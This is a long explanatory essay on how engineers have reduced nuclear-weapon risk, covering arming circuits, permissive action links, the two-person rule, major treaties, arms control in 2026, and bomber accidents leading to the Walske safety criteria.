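# Engineering Contributions to Reducing Nuclear Risk, and Whether AI Governance Has Comparable Tools

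## What engineers could change about the risk of nuclear war

Nuclear risk is the chance that a nuclear weapon explodes, in war or outside it. Nine states hold such weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) gives estimates of more than 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and more than 600 for China. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Most accounts credit leaders, treaties and the fear of retaliation, but engineers also worked to reduce the risk. They built locks for warheads, warheads that can burn or crash without a nuclear explosion, sensors that detect missiles, and instruments that let one state check on another. A technical lever is a device, measurement or design like these that lowers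 a risk or makes an agreement possible. Officials and governments decide whether to install it or sign the agreement.

### How a warhead is armed, and who may order its use

A nuclear warhead contains a core of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) surrounded by ordinary high explosive. Detonators must set off the explosive on all sides at almost the same instant, so that the blast squeezes the core and causes a runaway chain reaction. Controlling a warhead therefore mostly means controlling the electrical energy that can reach the detonators.

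Crews kept the core of an early American nuclear bomb outside the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal the core inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were quicker to use and safer for the people who handled them, but switches now had to provide the protection that physical separation had provided. Jason Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, describes this change in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

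In many bombs of that period, arming worked roughly as follows. A crew member flipped a control in the aircraft, which sent a 28-volt signal to a small motor that turned a "ready/safe" switch. Environmental sensing devices, usually accelerometers or barometers, were meant to close their own contacts only at the acceleration or altitude of a real delivery. The firing circuit could energize the detonators only after that. Many later American weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code.

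In the United States, the president alone may order nuclear use, without approval from Congress or the defense secretary. The crews who receive the order check its codes but not the reasons for it. The president also holds this authority in Russia, as does the top leadership in China, acting through the Central Military Commission. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Human control does not guarantee a good decision, and a lock opens for any order with valid codes, whether the order is wise or catastrophic.

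### The always/never problem

Military planners want a weapon that always works when properly ordered and never explodes otherwise. These demands conflict because any part that can block a wrong firing can also block a right one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a switch has a 1 in 100 chance of closing wrongly in an accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking open when the crew needs it. Three such switches in a row cut the chance of an accidental firing to 1 in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100), while the chance that the weapon works as ordered drops only from 99.9 to about 99.7 percent. This large gain in safety for a small loss in reliability depends on the switches failing independently, and a single fire can damage all three.

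When Sandia's engineers pushed for environmental sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that one more switch would make the warheads less reliable. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, Weaver writes, safety improvements that the designers thought urgent could wait years or decades for military approval and money from Congress. He also blames overconfidence, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident and existing practice seemed good enough.

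"Never" also had to be defined as a probability. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, so it recommended a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Another study estimated that with weapons loaded on aircraft, the chance of an explosion in any decade was one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set far stricter limits on a premature detonation from component failure before the arming signal: one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident.

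### Six routes to a nuclear explosion

What a technical lever can do depends on how the explosion would come about.

Engineers can make a deliberate nuclear attack less attractive to a government by building forces that would survive a first strike and sensors that make surprise hard to achieve, but no device prevents a determined leader from launching one.

More often, analysts worry about a conventional war that escalates to nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan, a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers, according to Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Experts also fear overreaction and escalation in a crisis between the United States and China, which have few risk-reduction arrangements, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences'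 *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). Better communication can help here. Washington and Moscow run nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock, and on September 11, 2001 the link was used to reassure the Kremlin that America's defensive posture was not aimed at Russia, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). A good line carries a message quickly, but it cannot settle the dispute or make the other side believe the message.

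Leaders might also launch in response to an attack that is not happening. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket rising off the coast of Norway and raised an alarm that reached President Boris Yeltsin (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997, *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*). The crews knew that a missile from an American submarine in those waters could put eight warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes. Better sensors, and sensors of more than one kind, make false alarms rarer and easier to recognize. They do not lengthen a missile's flight time, and whether to launch before the warheads land is a policy choice.

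Unauthorized use means that someone with access to a weapon (a rogue officer, an ally's troops, a thief) tries to fire it without an order. Coded locks directly address this danger, but they don't stop a person who lawfully holds the codes.

Engineers can most directly reduce the risk of accidental detonation, because its causes lie in wires, switches and explosives. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents with American weapons from 1951 to 1960 alone. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authority, but he also reports the conclusion of Sandia's own safety group that too few weapons had been in accidents to predict from that record how others would fare. Redesigning weapons makes a crash less likely to cause a nuclear explosion, but it does not change how many armed bombers are in the air. The United States kept armed B-52s in the air around the clock in the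 1960s. It ordered an end to the flights the day after one crashed with four weapons near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, which immediately removed the risk of further crashes on those patrols.

The remaining danger is the spread of weapons to new states or to terrorists. Secrecy proved a poor barrier. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American officials hunted for whoever had given away the bomb, and the scientists answered that Hiroshima had already revealed the main secret, that a bomb could be built. The physicist Frank von Hippel recounts this in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024) and adds that a report commissioned by the wartime project's commander had described how the United States enriched uranium and made plutonium. The spy Klaus Fuchs had also passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Fissile material is easier to control than knowledge because inspectors can measure it, guards can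 protect it, and laboratories may be able to trace it after a theft. These controls do not change a government's wish for the bomb. Perry World House notes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force the country to bargain away its program had not succeeded by 2026, and that North Korea showed no interest in slowing its work on delivery systems.

These routes can make one another more likely. A duty officer who would dismiss a radar blip in a quiet week is more likely to take it seriously during a war scare, and a government that fears a first strike may give weapons to more crews. A change that affects one route can therefore affect the others, and a political failure can undo the benefit of a good device.

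### The claim that there is no technical solution

The best-known case against expecting much from engineers came from two men who had run weapons research. Jerome Wiesner had just been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, published in *Scientific American*, Wiesner and York (1964) argued that further nuclear tests were unnecessary. They saw both sides gaining military power while their security steadily fell, and concluded, "It is our considered professional judgment that this dilemma has no technical solution." They warned that the great powers would end up worse off if they kept looking for answers only in science and technology. Garrett Hardin's *The tragedy of the commons* (1968), an essay on the ruin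 of shared resources, later quoted the passage and made it famous well beyond arms control.

Other insiders held similar views. In 1961 a panel of technical experts, apparently including York, sent the Kennedy administration a report on the test-ban talks. In the introduction, which accompanies Fisk's *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, the panel urged officials to understand the technical facts fully but not to let technical issues control their positions. The physicist Niels Bohr had gone further in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. He told President Roosevelt that only a universal agreement could prevent an arms race, and that it would require states to be more open about their industry and military preparations than they would normally accept.

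In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy interceptors against incoming missiles, over the objections of his science advisers. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, both senior government advisers, published an explanation of how an attacker could confuse or blind the system's radars with decoys and other countermeasures. Others predicted that defenses would speed up the arms race by driving the other side to build more offensive weapons. According to von Hippel this happened, and missiles with several independently aimed warheads were developed in anticipation of defenses. A treaty provided a way out, and von Hippel credits it in part to years of informal talks between American and Soviet scientists.

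But Wiesner and York's claim concerns a competition in which each side's gain alarms the other. Neither side gains from a bomb that goes off in a burning aircraft, so neither has reason to counter a fix, and a technical solution to such accidents can come close to complete. The claim is also about relying only on technology, which leaves room for engineering that supports political agreements. Their article argued for a test ban, and a government that signs one will want instruments, especially seismometers, to detect cheating. The claim does not settle how much of the fall in nuclear risk is due to engineering and how much to politics.

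### The main treaties

The dates below are those of signature.

| Year | Treaty | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests everywhere except underground | In force |
| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The spread of weapons beyond five recognized nuclear powers | In force; the 2026 review conference ended without consensus |
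| 1972 | SALT I, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Launchers for long-range missiles; missile defenses | The launcher limits were to last five years; the United States left the defense treaty in 2002 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | Never entered into force |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
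| 1991 | START I | 6,000 accountable long-range warheads a side | Expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Not in force; the US Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

The 1996 treaty shows that technical advice can fail to change a decision. President George W. Bush did not ask the Senate to reconsider its vote. The Obama administration said in 2009 that it would, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to update its review of the technical questions, as Pierce Corden recounts. The update came out in March 2012, but the Senate has still not voted again.

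### Arms control at the end of 2026

New START's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball blames President Trump for not trying to negotiate a successor and for turning down President Putin's offer to keep respecting the central limits in the meantime. Perry World House points to the war in Ukraine and to American worry that the US arsenal might not be enough given China's build-up. Russia and the United States still notify each other before certain missile launches and keep their risk reduction centres open, but China has barely any such agreements with the United States, according to ECFR.

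On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a four-point joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In its two sentences on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They gave no time frame and did not mention negotiations on arms reductions, and Putin conceded afterwards that the text set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

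The three governments had promised more in January 2022, when they joined Britain and France in making the same statement about nuclear war in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). The full text, which the Venezuelan daily Últimas Noticias printed in *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, also commits each of the five to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorized or unintended use. That commitment is the part closest to an engineer's work, and the Shenzhen text has no equivalent. The five powers have also held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but according to Kimball it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

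China has long insisted that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it will negotiate. In a hint of movement, Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen did not repeat that condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that morning that China had answered his appeals by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. ECFR suggests starting smaller, with a three-way agreement to announce missile launches in advance. It also proposes the option of a voluntary promise by all three countries to stay under New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but warns that such a promise could become unstable without verification.

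The prospects had not improved by December 5, when Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov spoke at a forum in Doha. He doubted that resuming two-way talks with Washington would be useful, citing successive American withdrawals from agreements, according to TASS's *Russian foreign minister outlines Moscow’s stance on Ukraine, nuclear security*. He also objected to the American condition that China take part, as Interfax reported in *Лавров не считает, что возвращение к старым договорам по контролю над вооружениями*. He argued that Russia has no military alliance with China, while the United States is allied with Britain and France, whose arsenals Moscow cannot ignore.

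## Code locks that block unauthorized use

The best-known safeguard against unauthorized use is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on many American nuclear weapons. Sandia's engineers developed it in the early 1960s, mainly because American officials feared that allied troops, or rebels among them, might take control of U.S. weapons in Europe.

### American weapons on allied airfields

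In early 1960, after Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, the United States began to station many more nuclear weapons in Europe. The law still required the weapons to stay in American custody, but in practice allied crews flew the aircraft and manned the launchers, while small American detachments guarded the warheads. Some allied aircraft stood on "quick reaction alert" with nuclear bombs on board.

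The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, sent a subcommittee to inspect the bases in November and December 1960. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. According to a much-repeated account, the visitors found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded by one young American sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

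Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, sent the findings to President Kennedy in a letter in February 1961 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He was blunter at a closed hearing the following year, where he called the arrangement "just a token custody on our part" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers seized the weapons. He also said that the Americans at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

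In 1958 the sociologist Fred Iklé and his colleagues at RAND, which worked mainly for the Air Force, examined how an accident, a blunder or a deliberate act by one disturbed person could cause a nuclear explosion. They recommended that two people take part in critical steps and that weapons carry locks. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a research program at the Livermore laboratory ran partly in conjunction with Iklé's work. Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer, did not work on the first locks and relied on documents and conversations with people who did.

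### A switch designed for another purpose

The first permissive action link (PAL) came out of work on preventing accidents. Environmental sensing devices cannot protect demolition munitions, because soldiers place these by hand and they never go through a distinctive environment, such as flight, that a device could detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented an electromechanical switch that would close only on a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, which served as a substitute for the flight conditions.

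Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, told Agnew about Sandia's work on such components in a routine briefing in 1960. After his trip to Europe, Agnew saw that the same switch could solve the custody problem, because nobody could use the weapon without the code.

Three high-level committees under military officers or Defense Department officials studied the idea of code locks in 1961. Some opposed any new hardware and held that better security was enough. The panel under Earl Partridge, a retired general, found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, according to a National Security Archive commentary that OpEdNews reprinted as *The U S Nuclear Presence*. The services also objected to the name Sandia's engineers had given the device, "prescribed action link," and insisted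 on "permissive," which sounded less like an order from civilians.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On April 6, 1961, Kennedy issued a first national security memorandum on the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe (*NSAM List*). He also stopped sending more weapons to allied forces while officials reviewed the arrangements. By May 1, 1962, he had decided to resume shipments, and his officials explained the decision that day to Holifield and senior members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962).

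On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. He based it on a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Two years later, Wiesner and Herbert York argued that the arms race had no technical solution. Both memoranda are in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

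Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each harder than the one before: to stop a single psychotic person, to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat, and to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought existing measures met the first aim at least in part. The last would need further development, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to get around the lock. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against lone individuals and to deter troops from using weapons without orders.

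He then set out five options and estimated how long each would take and what it would cost.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Installation complete | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $3 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8 million |
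| III | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces | December 1963 | $10 million |
| IV | Option III, plus American weapons committed to NATO, except on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15 million |
| V | Option IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. The larger bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock. Some older bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells would use mechanical combination locks until Sandia had something better. The plan left out the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon too small for the available hardware.

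The congressional committee that had called for locks thought Kennedy had gone too far. It wanted locks only on weapons that allies could reach and saw no reason to risk delays on American ships. Holifield blamed the idea, common among the president's advisers, that the United States should treat every ally and its own forces alike. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and soon to be NATO's commander, told the committee that a lock introduced in haste could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes or if communications failed.

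Wiesner had anticipated the objection. Commanders could hold the code at any level, and in an emergency they could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready for use as it was in 1962. If the custodian has the code, the lock still stops an ally who takes the bomb without his help, but it does not stop the custodian himself. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott 2005) describes the general dilemma. If one headquarters keeps every code, its destruction could disable the whole arsenal, but passing the codes further down the chain of command makes misuse more likely.

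### From the order to an armed weapon

Under *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Defense Department manual, using a weapon that an ally would deliver requires two orders through separate channels. NATO commanders authorize the allied unit to carry out the mission, and American commanders authorize the American custodians to hand over the weapon and release it for use. After the custodians check that the orders are valid, an operator sends the unlock code into the weapon, through a portable controller on early missiles or from the cockpit on many bombs. A switch inside the warhead closes, completing part of the arming circuit, only if the code is correct.

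After the correct code is entered, the crew must still arm the weapon in the ordinary way, and its environmental sensors must still detect a real delivery. Sandia deliberately kept the permissive action link (PAL) separate from the switches that protect against accidents, although both interrupt the same kind of circuit, because they need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, whereas commanders want the PAL unlocked soon after the order arrives so that the force is ready.

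In its manual's definition of a PAL, the Defense Department claims only that the device should "delay" a deliberate unauthorized attempt to cause a nuclear explosion. A delay is valuable if it gives American forces time to recover or destroy the weapon.

Engineers developed several categories of lock over the following decades. The public record on them is incomplete, and accounts disagree on some details.

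| Type | Typical weapons | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Artillery shells, demolition munitions, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | Three to five digits | Blocks access to a part or socket needed for arming |
| Category A | Pershing missile | One four-digit code | Electromechanical switch, which the crew operates on the ground |
| Category B | B28, B43, B53 and early B61 bombs | One four-digit code | Control from the cockpit; later models limit wrong tries |
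| Category C | Uncertain; possibly a late form of B | Six digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong tries |
| Category D | Lance missile, later artillery shells, several B61 bombs | Several six-digit codes | Separate codes for groups of weapons, training and disabling |
| Category F | Later B61 bombs | Twelve digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, a six-digit code has a million and a twelve-digit code has a trillion. The limit on tries matters at least as much. If a lock shuts down after ten wrong entries, a guesser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a single four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a single six-digit code.

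Multiple codes met some of the military's practical objections. A headquarters could unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked, and crews could rehearse with a training code that did not unlock anything. Features that disable a weapon addressed Wiesner's fourth aim. Livermore had begun work on a highly tamper-resistant system, and Sandia took over the project in 1963. Some later warheads can disable their own critical parts on command, and some do so when tampered with.

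### Two decades of adoption

In March 1963 the government gave the locks the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Stevens dates the first kits for missile units to 1961, only seven months after the funding arrived. But Wiesner wrote in May 1962 that initial production could begin in the immediate future, so any earlier kits were probably few.

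Smith and Cotter took about 25 pounds of equipment on commercial flights to Washington to brief officials, and later helped American officers in Europe work out how to manage and release the codes. Wiesner had assured Kennedy that the locks would not make the weapons themselves less reliable, but the batteries and chargers that powered the locks' controllers soon had problems, and Sandia had to send two more engineers to deal with them. Many officers felt that civilians had forced unnecessary hardware on them, and Stevens, who encountered this resentment himself, writes that some never got over it.

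The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Without locks, preventing an unauthorized launch depended on that order and on the custodians who would have had to carry it out.

In 1974 two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, fought each other, and the defense secretary learned that many American battlefield weapons still had no permissive action link (PAL). The military needed about two more years to finish installing them. Even in 1981 around half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended for some bombs as an interim measure in 1962. By 2005 the mechanical locks were no longer in the arsenal. Elliott's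 table for that year shows a category D or F lock on every bomb and cruise missile warhead, and lists the protection on warheads for long-range ballistic missiles as unknown.

### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Crews of U.S.-based Minuteman missiles must enter a code before they can launch. The Defense Department calls this the Positive Enable System and lists it separately from PALs because it controls the missile's launch. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Strategic Air Command had set the code to 00000000 so that it would not slow a launch. He recalled that the crews' checklist told them to make sure nobody had dialed any digit other than zero into the panel. Robert McNamara, who had ordered the locks as defense secretary, was outraged when Blair told him. According to Blair, the Air Force did not start using real codes until 1977.

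The Air Force denied Blair's account in a written answer to Congress, made public in 2014, which said that no Minuteman had ever had an enabling code of eight zeros. Elliott repeats Blair's account as fact and puts the delay at nearly 20 years, which is too long because the first Minutemen entered service in 1962. He also notes that eight digits fit no known PAL category, but this is a weak objection to Blair if the Minuteman lock was a separate system.

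Blair's recollection was detailed and first-hand, but the Air Force flatly denied it. Both could be right in a narrow sense if the Air Force had installed the panels but not yet activated the coding. Crews would then have seen a row of zeros that the service did not regard as a code, though this explanation is conjecture. If Blair was right about the practice, a device that civilian leaders had paid for and believed in gave almost no extra protection for up to 15 years, because the command in charge of it cared more about speed.

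### Crews, keys and separate storage

Even when the code offered no protection, one officer could not have launched a Minuteman missile. Two officers had to turn their keys together, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. This is an example of the two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with a weapon or a critical control, and each person knows enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

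The rule works well against Wiesner's lone psychotic, but it gives much less protection if a whole crew acts together or foreign troops overrun the site. It therefore suits submarines better than airfields in allied countries. A submarine is hard to capture, no ally shares custody of its missiles, and a headquarters may struggle to get a code to it. For these reasons, the US Navy long relied on procedure, which required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew to fire a missile. It added a coded control in the 1990s.

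Britain went further in relying on discipline. In the 1960s the Royal Navy rejected coded locks, partly because they would imply that senior officers might disobey orders. British crews armed the air force's WE.177 bombs with a simple cylindrical key, similar to a bicycle lock key, until the last of the bombs was retired in 1998. British Trident submarines also don't need a code from shore to fire. The American weapons assigned to British forces fell under NSAM 160, so for years Britain ran two systems side by side. No British weapon has ever gone off without authority, but that record covers a small arsenal under one country's control and offers little guidance on weapons that foreign pilots might fly away.

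Some states have instead stored weapon components separately. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and the U.S. Defense Department's manual allows for storing critical components separately until an authorized order arrives. Separate storage needs no code, but it slows any response, and the parts have to be assembled in a crisis, when the danger of unauthorized use may be greatest.

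### Whether a lock ever stopped anyone

There is no public record of a permissive action link (PAL) stopping someone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. Perhaps nobody ever tried, or guards and procedures stopped every attempt before anyone reached the lock. The locks may also have deterred some would-be thieves, and governments may have kept an incident secret.

The absence of unauthorized nuclear explosions since 1962 does not prove that the locks worked either, because there were none before then. About 17 years passed between Hiroshima and Kennedy's order, and about 64 have passed since. If the risk was constant within each period, 17 years without such an explosion are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk as high as 16 percent a year (0.84 multiplied by itself 17 times is about 0.05). For 64 years, the upper limit is about 4.6 percent. These limits are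 too loose to show whether the locks removed nine-tenths of the risk or none of it.

Political crises are better evidence that the danger was real. In April 1961, while French generals were in revolt in Algeria, France set off a nuclear device at its Saharan test site, and some accounts hold that the government hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels. During the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, the authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, where independent analysts believed the United States stored about 50 B61 bombs. Nobody reported an attempt to take them. Unlike in 1960, American officials had reason to assume that anyone who broke into the vaults would face a lock that limited the number of wrong codes they could try.

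The locks may also have encouraged governments to take more risks. They made it easier to spread weapons across allied bases in a crisis, which protected the weapons from a surprise attack but put them within reach of more people. Kennedy resumed the transfers to allied forces weeks before he signed NSAM 160. The locks reduced the risk if he would have continued the transfers without them, but if officials accepted wider dispersal because they expected locks, having more weapons in the field offset some of that benefit.

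A PAL also protects a weapon only until someone enters the code. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited nuclear strike, because the system cannot keep tight control while giving commanders the flexibility they need to fight. The article recommends that the United States rely less on limited nuclear options, a change in war plans that would need no new device.

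## Devices that prevent an accidental nuclear explosion

Coded locks guard against unauthorized use, but a weapon needs other devices to prevent an accidental explosion in a fire, crash or lightning strike. American engineers developed the most important of these devices after a series of aircraft accidents in the 1960s.

### Bombs in falling and burning aircraft

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One landed by parachute with little damage, while the other fell free and broke apart on impact. Neither exploded. Recovery crews dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland but did not find one part, which contained uranium, and the Air Force bought an easement that bars digging there without its permission.

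The accident exposed a weakness in sensors that respond to a bomb's motion. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one that a crew releases on purpose.

In December 1964, at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, the jet blast from another aircraft pushed a taxiing B-58 off an icy taxiway. The B-58 struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned. The bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated (Wolfgang, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, 2012).

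Contamination stayed close to the wreck at Bunker Hill, but two later crashes spread plutonium over wide areas. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on the ground, and cleanup crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. Searchers took until April to recover another bomb from the sea. On January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The high explosive in all four of its bombs detonated in the crash and fire, scattering plutonium. Crews spent four months removing about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

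The Defense Department lists 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980, none of which produced a nuclear yield. Safety devices also failed on weapons that had not been in a crash. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that 25 ready/safe switches operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of faulty equipment or human error.

### Why sealed warheads made the problem harder

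Storing the core apart from the bomb gave strong protection. In several early accidents the high explosive went off, but no radioactive material spread because the core was not inside. From 1952 an electric motor could drive the core into place along a screw. This spared the crew the delicate job of inserting the core in flight, but an accident could also start the motor.

Missiles made this arrangement impractical, since nobody can insert a core into a warhead in flight. Sealed warheads, which the United States introduced in 1957, also needed much less fissile material. But the plutonium was now permanently inside the explosive, so any detonation would scatter it, and a detonation in the right pattern would cause a nuclear explosion. In some early sealed designs, even a detonation that began at a single point could cause one.

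The weapons laboratories saw part of this danger. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), prepared with Los Alamos and Livermore nine months after Goldsboro, set out several principles that later designers kept. It advised designers to place several components between a source of energy and the detonators, each responding to a different condition. Because the detonators need a high voltage, it also advised storing energy in a form that cannot fire them directly, such as in a 28-volt battery. Parts that failed were to leave the weapon safe. The laboratories judged that the chance of an accidental explosion could never be called negligible, but thought it "relatively small."

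They had little evidence for that judgment. Engineers assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that a short circuit would turn the bomb into a dud. According to Donnell, later tests showed that cables, circuit boards and safety switches behaved unpredictably in accident conditions and could let stray electricity reach the circuits that charge the firing system. Stevens writes that designers did not fully appreciate the threat from accidents until about six years after the 1961 report.

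### The Walske criteria

The limits that Carl Walske set in March 1968 became known as the Walske criteria. He added a matching limit for one-point safety the next month.

| Situation | Limit on the probability of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling, before launch | 1 in a billion per warhead over its lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal environment, before launch | 1 in a million per warhead per accident |
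| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 per warhead |
| High explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in a million for a yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

Stevens explains how Walske and Sandia's engineers arrived at the first two numbers. An older requirement had limited the chance of a premature explosion to one in a million, but did not specify whether this applied to each weapon, each year or each accident. If it applied to each weapon, the total risk for a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons would be about 1 in 100, which no official could have defended. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and set a limit of one in a billion for normal conditions, which brought the risk for the whole stockpile down to about 1 in 100,000.

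The 25 switch failures show how strict the limit for normal conditions is. If they occurred among 10,000 weapons over 20 years, each weapon had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of a switch failure per year, or about 1 in 270 over a 30-year life. To keep the total risk over that life below one in a billion, the chance of all the weapon's other barriers failing together would have to be less than about 1 in 4 million.

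In an accident, a fragment or a fire is likely to set off a warhead's explosive at one point, and the lopsided blast should push the plutonium apart before a chain reaction can build up. In 1967 the laboratories were discussing a case in which a detonation at one particular point had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Multiplying this by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the detonation would start there gave one in a million, so the design seemed to pass. The limit on one-point detonations closed this loophole by requiring that the chance of a nuclear yield be no more than one in a million wherever the detonation starts. A design must also meet the limit through the shape and materials of the warhead itself, without a separate safety device.

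Walske wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that he understood the new standards would not increase development time or cost. The first weapon with a safety system designed to meet the electrical limits entered the stockpile nine years later.

### How enhanced nuclear detonation safety works

Later in 1968 Sandia set up an independent safety group, and Stan Spray led its study of how weapons behave in accidents. By 1972 the group and Sandia's component designers had developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS). ENDS was first used in 1977, in a version of the B61 bomb. The design follows three principles, which Sandia calls isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

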